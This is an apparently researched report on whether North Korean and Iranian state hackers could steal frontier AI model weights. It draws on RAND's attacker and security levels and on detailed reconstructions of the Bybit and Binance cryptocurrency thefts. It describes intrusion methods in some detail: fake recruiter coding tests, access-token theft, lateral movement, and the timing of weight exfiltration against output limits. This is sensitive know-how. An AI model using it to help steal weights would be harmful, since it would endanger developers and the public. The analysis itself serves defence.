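# Capabilities of North Korean, Iranian and other mid-tier state hackers against AI developers

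## Model weights, state hackers and levels of security

North Korea, Iran, Vietnam and some other states run standing hacking programmes with fewer people, software exploits and intelligence resources than China or Russia. These mid-tier states have used their hackers to steal money, spy on governments and companies, and sabotage computer systems. All of them could use the model weights held by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Whether a mid-tier state could copy those weights depends on how well the developer guards them and how much effort the state puts into a single operation.

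### What a thief would take

The AI models behind chatbots consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and the trained weights hold the model's abilities. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without the developer.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit American research organisation RAND, explains why a stolen copy of a model's weights is so valuable. The weights are the end product of computing power, data and research that a rival would otherwise have to pay for. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).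 The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights because it is small and many employees know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or misuse filters, and no one can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

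*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on model weights to the research know-how behind the models. An employee can give away a training technique in a conversation, but the technique is useful only to a buyer or a state with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A weight file works at once, so a country that could not train a frontier model itself has more reason to steal weights than techniques.

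The size of model weights is an obstacle to stealing them, but size alone protects very little. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, already a compact format; at sixteen bits, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Copying 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed, and nearly five months at one megabit per second.

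The size of model weights therefore helps a defender who limits how fast data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits of this kind in place. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that copying the weights before its staff noticed would be very difficult.

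The longer a thief takes to copy the weights, the more likely the defender is to notice. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief on any given day, the thief stays hidden for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a thief who needs five days succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, and one who needs 150 days about 22 per cent of the time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this model and estimates that compression could cut the copying time from months to days, though its experiments used models far smaller than a frontier system. The security specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence with little effect on customers, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

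### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* also defines terms for how strong an attack is and how much security is needed to stop it. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion): six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts, and two insider-threat specialists.

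With their help the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. A vector went on the list if the researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, which includes social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access)
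- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply-chain attacks, which reach the target through software or services it trusts
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for attackers at five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. RAND defined each level by an approximate upper limit on the people, time and money behind one operation.

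| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
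| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match its five levels of attacker capacity, OC1 to OC5. An SL3 system can probably stop OC3 attackers, such as cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

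Moving from SL3 to SL4 is expensive. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL4 a developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

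These levels are based on expert judgement. The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Where North Korean and Iranian operations might fall

RAND's categories apply to operations, and one state can mount operations at several levels, so North Korea as a whole cannot be classed as OC3 or OC4. RAND puts capable hacker groups at OC2 when they carry out untargeted or low-priority attacks, but the same people could work at OC4 if given a year and a larger team.

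Where particular North Korean or Iranian operations fall has to be inferred from the definitions. A routine operation, in which a handful of hackers might spend weeks or months winning one engineer's trust and reuse servers and malware from earlier work, fits within OC3. A top-priority operation ordered by the leadership could plausibly draw on about a hundred specialists for a year, which would put it in OC4. OC5 looks out of reach for both countries, mainly because it requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has built up over decades.

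There are good reasons to dispute this. RAND itself equates highly resourced state operations with OC5, and its evidence of how heavily "highly resourced" states invest includes an estimate of North Korea's spending on hacking, sourced to a 2015 BBC interview with a defector. Money is also an awkward measure for a state that can assign people to a task, because $10 million buys far more working time in Pyongyang than in San Francisco.

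The scale also assumes that each level has all the abilities of the levels below it and more, but real programmes are uneven. A North Korean team might match OC4 in patience and numbers but be unable to tap an American telephone network or send officers into a data centre. A state that gets its own agent hired by the developer combines an insider, whom RAND places in OC3, with the backing of a government. RAND acknowledges this simplification and advises companies to pick the level that fits best and adjust their defences where a real attacker differs from it.

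The boundary between OC3 and OC4 matters most in practice. RAND found eight attack vectors that were probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against them. Anthropic said its more than 100 security controls in 2025 were aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not insiders recruited by a state. A routine North Korean operation could fall inside or outside that policy, depending on how closely the hackers tailored it to the company.

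### The organisations behind the hackers

North Korea runs most of its known hacking through the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (Collins, 2026) traces the agency to 2009, when the state merged the army's reconnaissance bureau with two ruling-party organs, one for operations and one for overseas intelligence. The bureau is formally part of the army but reports directly to Kim Jong Un. It also carries out abductions, assassinations and sabotage. Collins, a former US Army analyst who writes for a human rights organisation, judges that hacking has grown more in importance to the regime than any of the bureau's other functions. He writes that most of its hackers start training in grade school and go on to leading technical universities.

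The bureau has probably changed its name and expanded its work. The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025) that a senior North Korean official had referred to a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau" in September 2025, and that South Korea's unification ministry presumed this was the old agency, expanded. The ministry connected the change with the spy satellite that North Korea launched in 2023. Daily NK, a news outlet that relies on sources inside the country, described a single agency that combines satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence. If that is right, hackers targeting a foreign company could more easily get help from officers who recruit people.

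Daily NK's earlier report, *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (2025), said Kim had ordered the creation of a new "Research Center 227" under the bureau to work on hacking with AI. Both accounts are hard to check from outside.

Four names recur in accounts of North Korean hacking. Lazarus is the oldest and most loosely used. Some analysts apply it to one group and others to almost all of the country's state hackers. Collins associates it with theft from governments and multinational companies. TraderTraitor is the US government's name for a group that steals cryptocurrency. Kimsuky mostly spies on diplomats, academics and policy specialists, often by posing as someone they would want to talk to. Andariel collects military intelligence, and Collins describes its work against South Korean and American forces.

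Iran divides its state hacking between two rival services. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps is a military force separate from the regular army, with its own intelligence arm. The Ministry of Intelligence is a civilian department. Researchers usually link the hacking group Charming Kitten, known for patient impersonation, to the Guards, and the group MuddyWater to the ministry. Both services also use contractors and front companies, so the people who carry out an operation for the Iranian state may not be serving officers.

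### Names and attribution

TraderTraitor is also called Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces. Each security company sees a different part of an attacker's activity through its own customers and products, and names the cluster it sees. Microsoft gives North Korean groups names ending in "Sleet" and Iranian ones names ending in "Sandstorm". Palo Alto Networks uses "Pisces" for North Korea. Mandiant, now part of Google, labels a cluster "UNC", for uncategorised, until it has enough evidence to assign it to a known group. Two companies' clusters may overlap without matching, so a table of equivalent names is only approximate.

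Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, builds on the same clusters. Investigators compare malware with earlier samples, trace the attackers' servers and accounts, and look at their working hours, language and choice of victims. They can also follow stolen cryptocurrency on public ledgers. Governments may add intercepted communications or human sources that they do not publish. Careful reports state a level of confidence, which is often higher for the state behind an attack than for the unit that carried it out.

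Attackers can plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried traces that pointed to Lazarus, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

### The attacks nobody reports

The public record includes only attacks that someone detected and chose to disclose. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected operations leads people to underestimate how common and feasible advanced methods are. Outsiders cannot check the experts' claim. It may also apply less to the everyday work of North Korea or Iran, because it concerns the best-resourced operations.

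The gap between North Korea's known and actual thefts probably depends on what its hackers were after. An exchange that loses a fortune in cryptocurrency notices within hours, and anyone can watch the coins move. An AI developer may not notice that its model weights have been copied, because it still has the originals. The long public list of North Korean cryptocurrency thefts is therefore good evidence of what the country's hackers can break into, but the absence of a known weight theft is much weaker evidence that none has happened.

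## North Korea's programme from DarkSeoul to the Bybit theft

Between 2013 and 2025, North Korea's hackers went from wiping computers in South Korea to stealing about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. In that time they learned to stay inside a network for months, copy out large amounts of data and work out how a company approves its most sensitive actions. Stealing model weights would require much the same skills.

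### Sabotage and bank robbery, 2013 to 2017

On 20 March 2013 malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, an attack that security researchers named DarkSeoul. The South Korean government blamed North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and said the hackers had spent at least eight months preparing. Wiping a hard disk takes little skill, but the hackers needed more to reach so many machines at once. They spread the malware through servers that the victims used to send software updates to their staff.

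In November 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures, the American film studio, which was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. They wiped computers there too, but first they copied unreleased films, staff records and executives' emails, which they published over the following weeks. They claimed to have taken 100 terabytes. That figure is unconfirmed, and they published far less, but even 2% of the claimed total would exceed the 1.56 terabytes of the Kimi K3 model's weights. A film studio in 2014 had little reason to limit how much data left its network.

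The robbery of Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 took more patience. According to American prosecutors, the hackers had broken into the bank about a year earlier and used the time to learn how its staff sent and checked payments. They sent orders in the bank's name asking the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to move nearly $1 billion, and tampered with the software that recorded and printed the orders so that nobody would notice in time. Most of the payments failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of that disappeared through casinos.

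WannaCry, a program released in May 2017, encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and an unidentified group had leaked a month earlier. The hackers showed that they could quickly put someone else's advanced tool to use, but they also lost control of it. A British researcher halted the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked, and the ransoms came to little more than $100,000.

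In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry attacks. Its evidence included email accounts and code that the hackers had used in more than one of the attacks.

### Cryptocurrency thefts up to DMM Bitcoin

Cryptocurrency suited North Korea better than bank transfers because no bank can reverse a payment. The hackers stole $1.35 billion in 2022, then a record for a single year, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic cited in Expert Insights' *North Korean Hackers Steal $2 Billion In Record-Breaking Crypto Heists* (2025). Two of that year's best-known victims, Ronin and Harmony, ran "bridges", services that move assets from one blockchain to another.

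The hackers then turned to exchanges and the companies that supply them. Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* reports that another tracing company, TRM Labs, saw this shift in the largest thefts of 2023 to 2025. Fewer relied on programming errors in blockchain software, and more relied on stolen keys, deceived staff and tampered web pages, which are problems any technology company can have.

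DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost $308 million in May 2024. The FBI, a US Defense Department cybercrime centre and Japan's National Police Agency described the theft that December. In March, about two months before the theft, a TraderTraitor hacker posing as a recruiter contacted an employee of Ginco, a DMM supplier that made wallet software for companies, and sent him a coding test that contained malware. From mid-May the hackers used his stolen login session to pose as him on Ginco's internal communications system. Late that month they probably altered a genuine payment request from a DMM employee.

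### How much North Korea has stolen

The table below gives estimates of North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts from Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Elliptic. Chainalysis' figures come from CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025), The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026), and an Asia Times reprint of Chainalysis' own text. TRM Labs' figures come from its *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) and *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). Elliptic's come from Expert Insights and SecurityWeek (2025). Percentages are North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency that hackers stole in the period.

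| Period | Chainalysis | TRM Labs | Elliptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15% | under 10% | – |
| 2022 | – | 22% | $1.35 billion |
| 2023 | – | 37% | – |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion (61%) | 39% | about a third of the 2025 figure |
| 2025 | at least $2.02 billion (nearly 60%) | 64% | over $2 billion by October |
| 2026, to late October | nearly 89% | $7.4 billion (85%) | – |
| Running total | at least $6.75 billion to the end of 2025 | $12.8 billion from 2017 to October 2026 | over $6 billion to October 2025 |

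The companies' figures differ mainly because they do not attribute the same thefts to North Korea. SecurityWeek quotes Elliptic as saying that attribution "is not an exact science". In Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency this year* (2025), Elliptic says it knows of many thefts that look North Korean but lack enough evidence to include. Elliptic called its 2025 figure almost triple the 2024 one, which implies roughly $700 million for 2024, about half of Chainalysis's count.

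They also count different things. TRM includes only hacks and exploits, as CoinGeek notes, and leaves out phishing, fraud and the wages of North Koreans working abroad under false names. Chainalysis puts North Korea's share for 2025 at nearly 60 per cent of everything stolen, or 76 per cent excluding thefts from individuals' own wallets. The worldwide total that year was $3.4 billion by Chainalysis' count and $2.7 billion by TRM's. A smaller difference comes from the time at which stolen funds are valued in dollars, which partly explains why published figures for Bybit range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

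Running totals are hard to compare. Without 2026, TRM's total for 2017 to 2025 is $5.4 billion, well below Chainalysis' $6.75 billion. The Record says the $6.75 billion counts thefts from 2022, when Chainalysis began tracking, while Asia News Network treats it as cumulative. In The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* (2026), Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX gives a minimum of about $13.5 billion. That is close to Chainalysis' total plus the two exchange thefts of September and October 2026. If he calculated it that way, his figure leaves out more than half a billion dollars stolen that spring.

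A few thefts account for most of the money in all of these figures. TRM attributes $9.1 billion of its $12.8 billion total to five thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance to TraderTraitor. That theft makes up about 86 per cent of TRM's figure for 2026. Until then, the amount stolen had appeared to be falling, with $643 million taken in the first half of 2026 compared with about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

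Averages have the same weakness. The Korea Times, citing Chainalysis, reports that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If Chainalysis' total for 2026 is close to TRM's, that average implies about 40 attacks, and without Binance the average would be about $27 million, lower than in 2021. The yearly figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the typical North Korean operation has improved, but better evidence that the best teams can breach a very large company every year or so.

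Two thefts in April 2026 show more about the hackers' skill. TRM found that people acting for North Korea met employees of the trading platform Drift in person over several months before $285 million was stolen from it. TRM thinks this may be a first for the country's cryptocurrency thefts, and it attributes the operation to a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor. RAND's list of attack vectors classes cultivating staff face to face as human intelligence, an area in which North Korean hackers had previously shown little ability. Later that month, TraderTraitor stole $292 million from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency service. It altered two servers to give false information, then flooded the unaltered servers with traffic until KelpDAO's system relied on the altered ones.

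### Staff, training and budget

No outsider has been able to count North Korea's hackers. South Korea's defence ministry has put the country's cyber force at about 6,800 people. Kim Heung-kwang, a computer science professor who fled North Korea in 2004, told the BBC in 2015 that there were about 6,000 and that hacking took between 10 and 20 per cent of the military budget. Neither figure separates the few who could rob a major exchange from those who do simpler work.

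The Korea Times reports that specialised training in cyberwarfare lasts three to five years and goes to students who show an early talent for mathematics and science. Barnhart says that TraderTraitor has some of the programme's most experienced operators, who came from the older bank-robbing units that security companies call APT38. If he is right, some of the people robbing exchanges today may have spent ten years studying how financial companies approve payments. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* argues that the hackers, as state employees, can spend months on one operation, which few criminal gangs could do.

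RAND cites an alleged budget for the programme of $400 million to $800 million a year. The figure rests solely on an estimate Kim made more than ten years after he left the country, but it is not absurd. The Korea Times equates the $6.36 billion taken from Binance with 22 per cent of North Korea's output in 2025, which implies an economy of about $29 billion. The alleged budget would be 1.4 to 2.8 per cent of that, and the $2.02 billion that Chainalysis counted for 2025 would have covered it at least two and a half times.

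Dividing the alleged budget by 6,000 to 6,800 people gives a rough cost of about $60,000 to $130,000 per person per year, including equipment and overheads. Ten people working for three months would cost $150,000 to $330,000, well below the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. A hundred people working for a year would cost $6 million to $13 million, close to RAND's limit for OC4, and would take up less than 2 per cent of the workforce. On these numbers, North Korea could afford several OC4 operations at once. It is harder to say whether it has enough people with the necessary skills.

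### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a "cold wallet", whose secret keys stay offline. NCC Group, a security company, notes that at least three people had to sign any transfer out of it. The signers prepared and reviewed transfers on a web page run by another company, Safe, and then approved them on small hardware devices that held their keys. The hackers attacked the web page, so they didn't have to steal the three or more keys needed to rob the wallet directly.

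The hackers began on 4 February 2025 with one of Safe's software developers. Sygnia, a security company hired by Bybit, found that they took over the developer's Mac through social engineering (Cyber Security News, *Bybit Hack*). Safe and its investigators, Google's Mandiant, traced the infection to a software project that posed as a stock-investment simulator. The hackers probably chose the developer deliberately, since Safe said he was "one of the very few personnel" with a higher level of access (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2025).

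The hackers used his laptop to get into Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider that hosted its web page. Safe required its staff to confirm their identity with a second device, such as a phone, every 12 hours. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the hackers tried and failed to register a device of their own. They then stole the developer's active access tokens, the temporary credentials that the cloud service issued after he logged in. Anyone holding a valid token had the same access as the developer.

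From 5 to 17 February the hackers explored Safe's cloud account, keeping to the developer's working hours so that their activity would look like his. On 19 February they replaced a file on Safe's web page, at 15:29:25 UTC according to Verichains, another security company working for Bybit (Richardson, 2025, *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*). The new file changed only transactions from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, which the hackers had perhaps used for testing, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing unusual.

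On 21 February, Bybit's staff started to move some ether from the cold wallet to a wallet for everyday use. Safe's page showed them the transfer they expected, but it sent their hardware devices an instruction that would give the hackers control of the cold wallet. The signers approved it, and the hackers took about 400,000 ether. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the hackers removed their code from the page two minutes after the theft.

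The intruders had spent 17 days on the laptop and 16 in the cloud account, and the altered page had been live for about two days. Nobody outside North Korea knows how much additional time they spent choosing a developer, preparing the bait, learning how Bybit used Safe and writing the code.

### How firm the evidence is

Sygnia and Verichains examined the computers Bybit's signers had used and found the altered file in the browsers' saved data. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes Sygnia as saying it had found no break-in at Bybit. Bybit was paying for that investigation and had good reason to want the fault to lie elsewhere, but Safe confirmed that the intrusion had happened on its own side.

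The first few days are less certain. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe called its account preliminary and admitted gaps, because the hackers had deleted their malware and the command history from the laptop. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe as calling the attack "highly sophisticated". Victims often say this, and the published findings only partly support it. The hackers were careful and combined skills in Mac malware, cloud systems and blockchain contracts. But no investigator reported a zero-day, and Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* found no flaw in the wallet's blockchain code.

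Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed TraderTraitor. The notice listed addresses that held or had held the stolen money but did not explain how the FBI knew who controlled them. Mandiant separately linked the theft to TraderTraitor through web domains it had already tied to the group. These findings, and the use of a similar method against DMM Bitcoin nine months earlier, make this one of the stronger attributions to North Korea.

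### Laundering the money

The hackers had to launder the stolen ether quickly because anyone could see which addresses held it. Within days, the FBI said they had spread the funds across thousands of addresses and converted some of the money to bitcoin. TRM found that between 24 February and 2 March they exchanged most of the ether through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another without requiring identification. Within a month of the theft, they had converted about 86 per cent of the ether to bitcoin, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*.

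Turning bitcoin into ordinary money takes longer and requires outside help. The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales* (2025) cites Chainalysis' finding that North Korean hackers favour Chinese-language laundering services, which typically take about 45 days to process the proceeds of a large theft. The Record adds that the hackers usually move around $500,000 at a time. In October 2025, a team that monitors sanctions for the United States, South Korea, Japan and other governments reported on the brokers who do the final exchange. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026), the team found that the brokers worked in China, Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and that money from hacking and overseas IT work passed through at least 15 Chinese banks.

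Hackers who steal model weights for their own government's use can skip this stage, which is when exchanges and police have the best chance of recovering some of what was stolen.

### Which controls would have stopped the theft

The first chance to stop the hackers was on the developer's laptop, where he ran an outside project and also managed Safe's cloud account. If he had managed the account from a separate computer, the malware would have had no tokens to steal.

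Better control of the tokens would have helped, but probably less. Safe could have restricted its cloud account to known devices or network addresses, so a copied token would not work elsewhere. Hackers who control the laptop can sometimes get round this by sending their requests through it. Shorter sessions would have forced the hackers to steal tokens more often, which their malware could do each time the developer logged in.

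Checks on the web page would have been stronger, because they need not have depended on the laptop. Safe could have required a second employee to approve every change to the live page. It could also have had a separate system compare the published files with the approved versions every few minutes. The altered file was online for about two days, so even an hourly comparison would have found it in time.

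Bybit had the last chance to stop the theft. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices. These devices often show complex transactions in a form that few people can read, so the signers would have needed separate software to translate the request. A limit on the size of transfers might not have prevented the theft, because the instruction they approved changed who controlled the wallet. A compulsory delay before any such change took effect would have given them time to notice and cancel it.

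Bybit's defence appeared to have at least three layers, one for each signer, but all the signers relied on the same web page to see what a transaction would do. That check therefore had only one layer, too few even for RAND's SL3. The theft shows that North Korean hackers can find such a shared weakness in a company they have never broken into, but not that they could have beaten two independent defences.

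The Bybit theft also did not test the hackers' ability to steal a large file. They needed to send only a small amount of code into Safe's cloud account, and the money then moved over a public network. To copy 1.56 terabytes of model weights in the 16 days they spent there, they would have had to send about 9 megabits per second, day and night. An ordinary office connection can carry that easily, but such traffic outside the developer's working hours would have ruined their disguise.

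## The 2026 Binance theft and the route from laptop to cloud

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, roughly four times what Bybit had lost. At Bybit they had altered a supplier's web page, but at Binance they moved from one engineer's laptop to his colleagues' computers and then to the servers that controlled the company's money. A thief who wanted model weights would probably have to take a similar route.

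Almost everything known about what happened inside Binance comes from the company's preliminary report of 3 November. Binance has hired outside security firms to audit its systems, but Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) says that in early December it had not said when they would finish. The company has already revised its account once. Its *Security Incident Update*, posted a few hours after the theft, pointed to one engineer's laptop, but later that day Binance said it had found other points of entry. The withdrawals are better documented because tracing companies could follow the money themselves.

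### A tampered installer and a fake job

In June an engineer who maintained Binance's wallet systems searched the web for a popular AI coding tool. According to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), the attack began with an advert for a tampered version. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) says he installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what his job was and who worked with him. An advert reaches anyone who searches for the tool, so the hackers may not have been targeting Binance at first.

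In September someone calling himself a project director approached a different Binance engineer on a real job site, where the engineer's profile mentioned his work at Binance. Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* describes two interviews. One was a live video call with a supposed personnel officer, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. The other was on a chat app with the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist. Towards the end, the "chief executive" told the engineer to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. Setting up the assignment ran malware that replaced part of a common developers' tool, contacted the hackers' server and deleted traces of itself.

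Binance called this "zero-day malware" and said its security software had not detected it. Help Net Security reports that Will Dormann, who analyses software vulnerabilities, replied that there is no such thing. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker has not yet fixed, and Binance's account of the laptop infections mentions no such flaw. The engineers ran the programs themselves. Professional teams routinely write malware that a security product does not recognise, so this part of the theft is little evidence of whether the hackers can find zero-days.

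### Why fake recruiters succeed

North Korean hackers have posed as recruiters for years. In a campaign called Operation Dream Job, Lazarus hackers offer people jobs at well-known companies and send them infected files. The theft from DMM Bitcoin in 2024 also began with a fake recruiter and a coding test. Another campaign, Contagious Interview, mainly targets software developers. Cryptonews' *CZ Warns of Advanced North Korean Hackers Posing as Job Candidates* reports that the hackers registered American companies to make their offers look real. Researchers at the security company Silent Push traced one of these companies to a vacant lot in South Carolina and another to a small tax office in Buffalo. Other hackers built fake skills-test websites imitating the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood. Binance has not linked its breach to Operation Dream Job or Contagious Interview.

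The method is well suited to attacking technology companies. Programmers expect coding tests, so a stranger's request to run some code doesn't seem odd. Those looking for a new job also have a reason to hide the search from their employer, which probably makes them less likely to ask the security team about a strange file. The hackers can learn from a programmer's public profile where he works and often what he works on.

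ABP Live's *North Korean Hackers Are Sneaking Into Crypto Firms With Fake CVs* (2025) quotes a public post from September 2025 in which Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned that North Korean hackers pose as employers as well as job candidates. A year later, someone posing as an employer deceived a Binance engineer. Engineers at frontier AI developers are probably no harder to approach, since rival companies compete openly for them and unexpected messages from recruiters are routine.

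### Nine days inside Binance

On 20 October the hackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer they had infected in June, and the other to a software engineer on the same team. On the wallet engineer's machine they found an access token that let its holder deploy containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and many companies run most of their online services in containers. With the token, the hackers could run a program of their choice on Binance's servers.

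They waited until 29 October. Engadget's *Binance attackers used fake job interviews* reports that they then logged into the software engineer's computer, used the credentials they had stolen from the wallet engineer and started a malicious script. Their new container gave them access to the signing service, the internal system that approves withdrawals from Binance's hot wallets (which stay online so that customers can withdraw money quickly). Binance found no evidence that anyone had copied the wallets' secret keys, which the hackers didn't need because the signing service would use the keys for them.

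Binance had dealt with the infected laptop in June, but the hackers kept what they had learned. Four months later, one man's computer still held a token that could be used to reach the company's money, even though Binance knew the hackers had identified him. Moving such tokens off laptops, or requiring a second person to approve each new container, would have blocked this route.

ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security, who found it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transfer. The hackers got past more controls than at Bybit. They evaded the security software on the laptop, moved from one employee's computer to others, deployed their own software and got round the checks on withdrawals. RAND requires four independent layers at SL4. These four controls don't appear to have been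 independent, because one token seems to have let the hackers past the last two.

### Twenty minutes of withdrawals

Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reconstructs the theft from data published by TRM Labs and Elliptic. The hackers put small sums into a new wallet at least 36 hours before the theft, using Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. On the day of the theft, they tested a wallet-emptying program on two wallets, then rehearsed the final version on a third about four hours before the theft. TRM saw the same pattern of preparation in the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts.

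The withdrawals began at 20:05 UTC, when five Binance wallets started sending XRP, a cryptocurrency, to a single address. Within 20 minutes the hackers had also taken bitcoin worth about $1.47 billion and emptied an Ethereum wallet of about $2.5 billion in one transaction. Smaller withdrawals continued until just before midnight.

On Ethereum, the hackers used a feature introduced in 2025 that lets a wallet's owner hand control of it to a program. The owner's signature doesn't cover the amount or recipient of any later transfer. Each signature has to match the wallet's running count of transactions, which kept rising because Binance's customers were using the wallet. The hackers obtained 50 signatures for successive numbers, and one of them matched. TRM took this as a sign that the hackers had limited time or had to pass their requests through another system. The handover stayed in force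 until Binance cancelled it at 00:10, so for almost four hours the hackers could also take new deposits.

The attackers emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary transfers, which carried valid signatures from several kinds of key. TRM concluded that Binance's own signing system had most likely signed the transfers. It based this on public records, before Binance published its report, so the last stage of the intrusion is the best-supported part of the account.

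### What was frozen, and who was blamed

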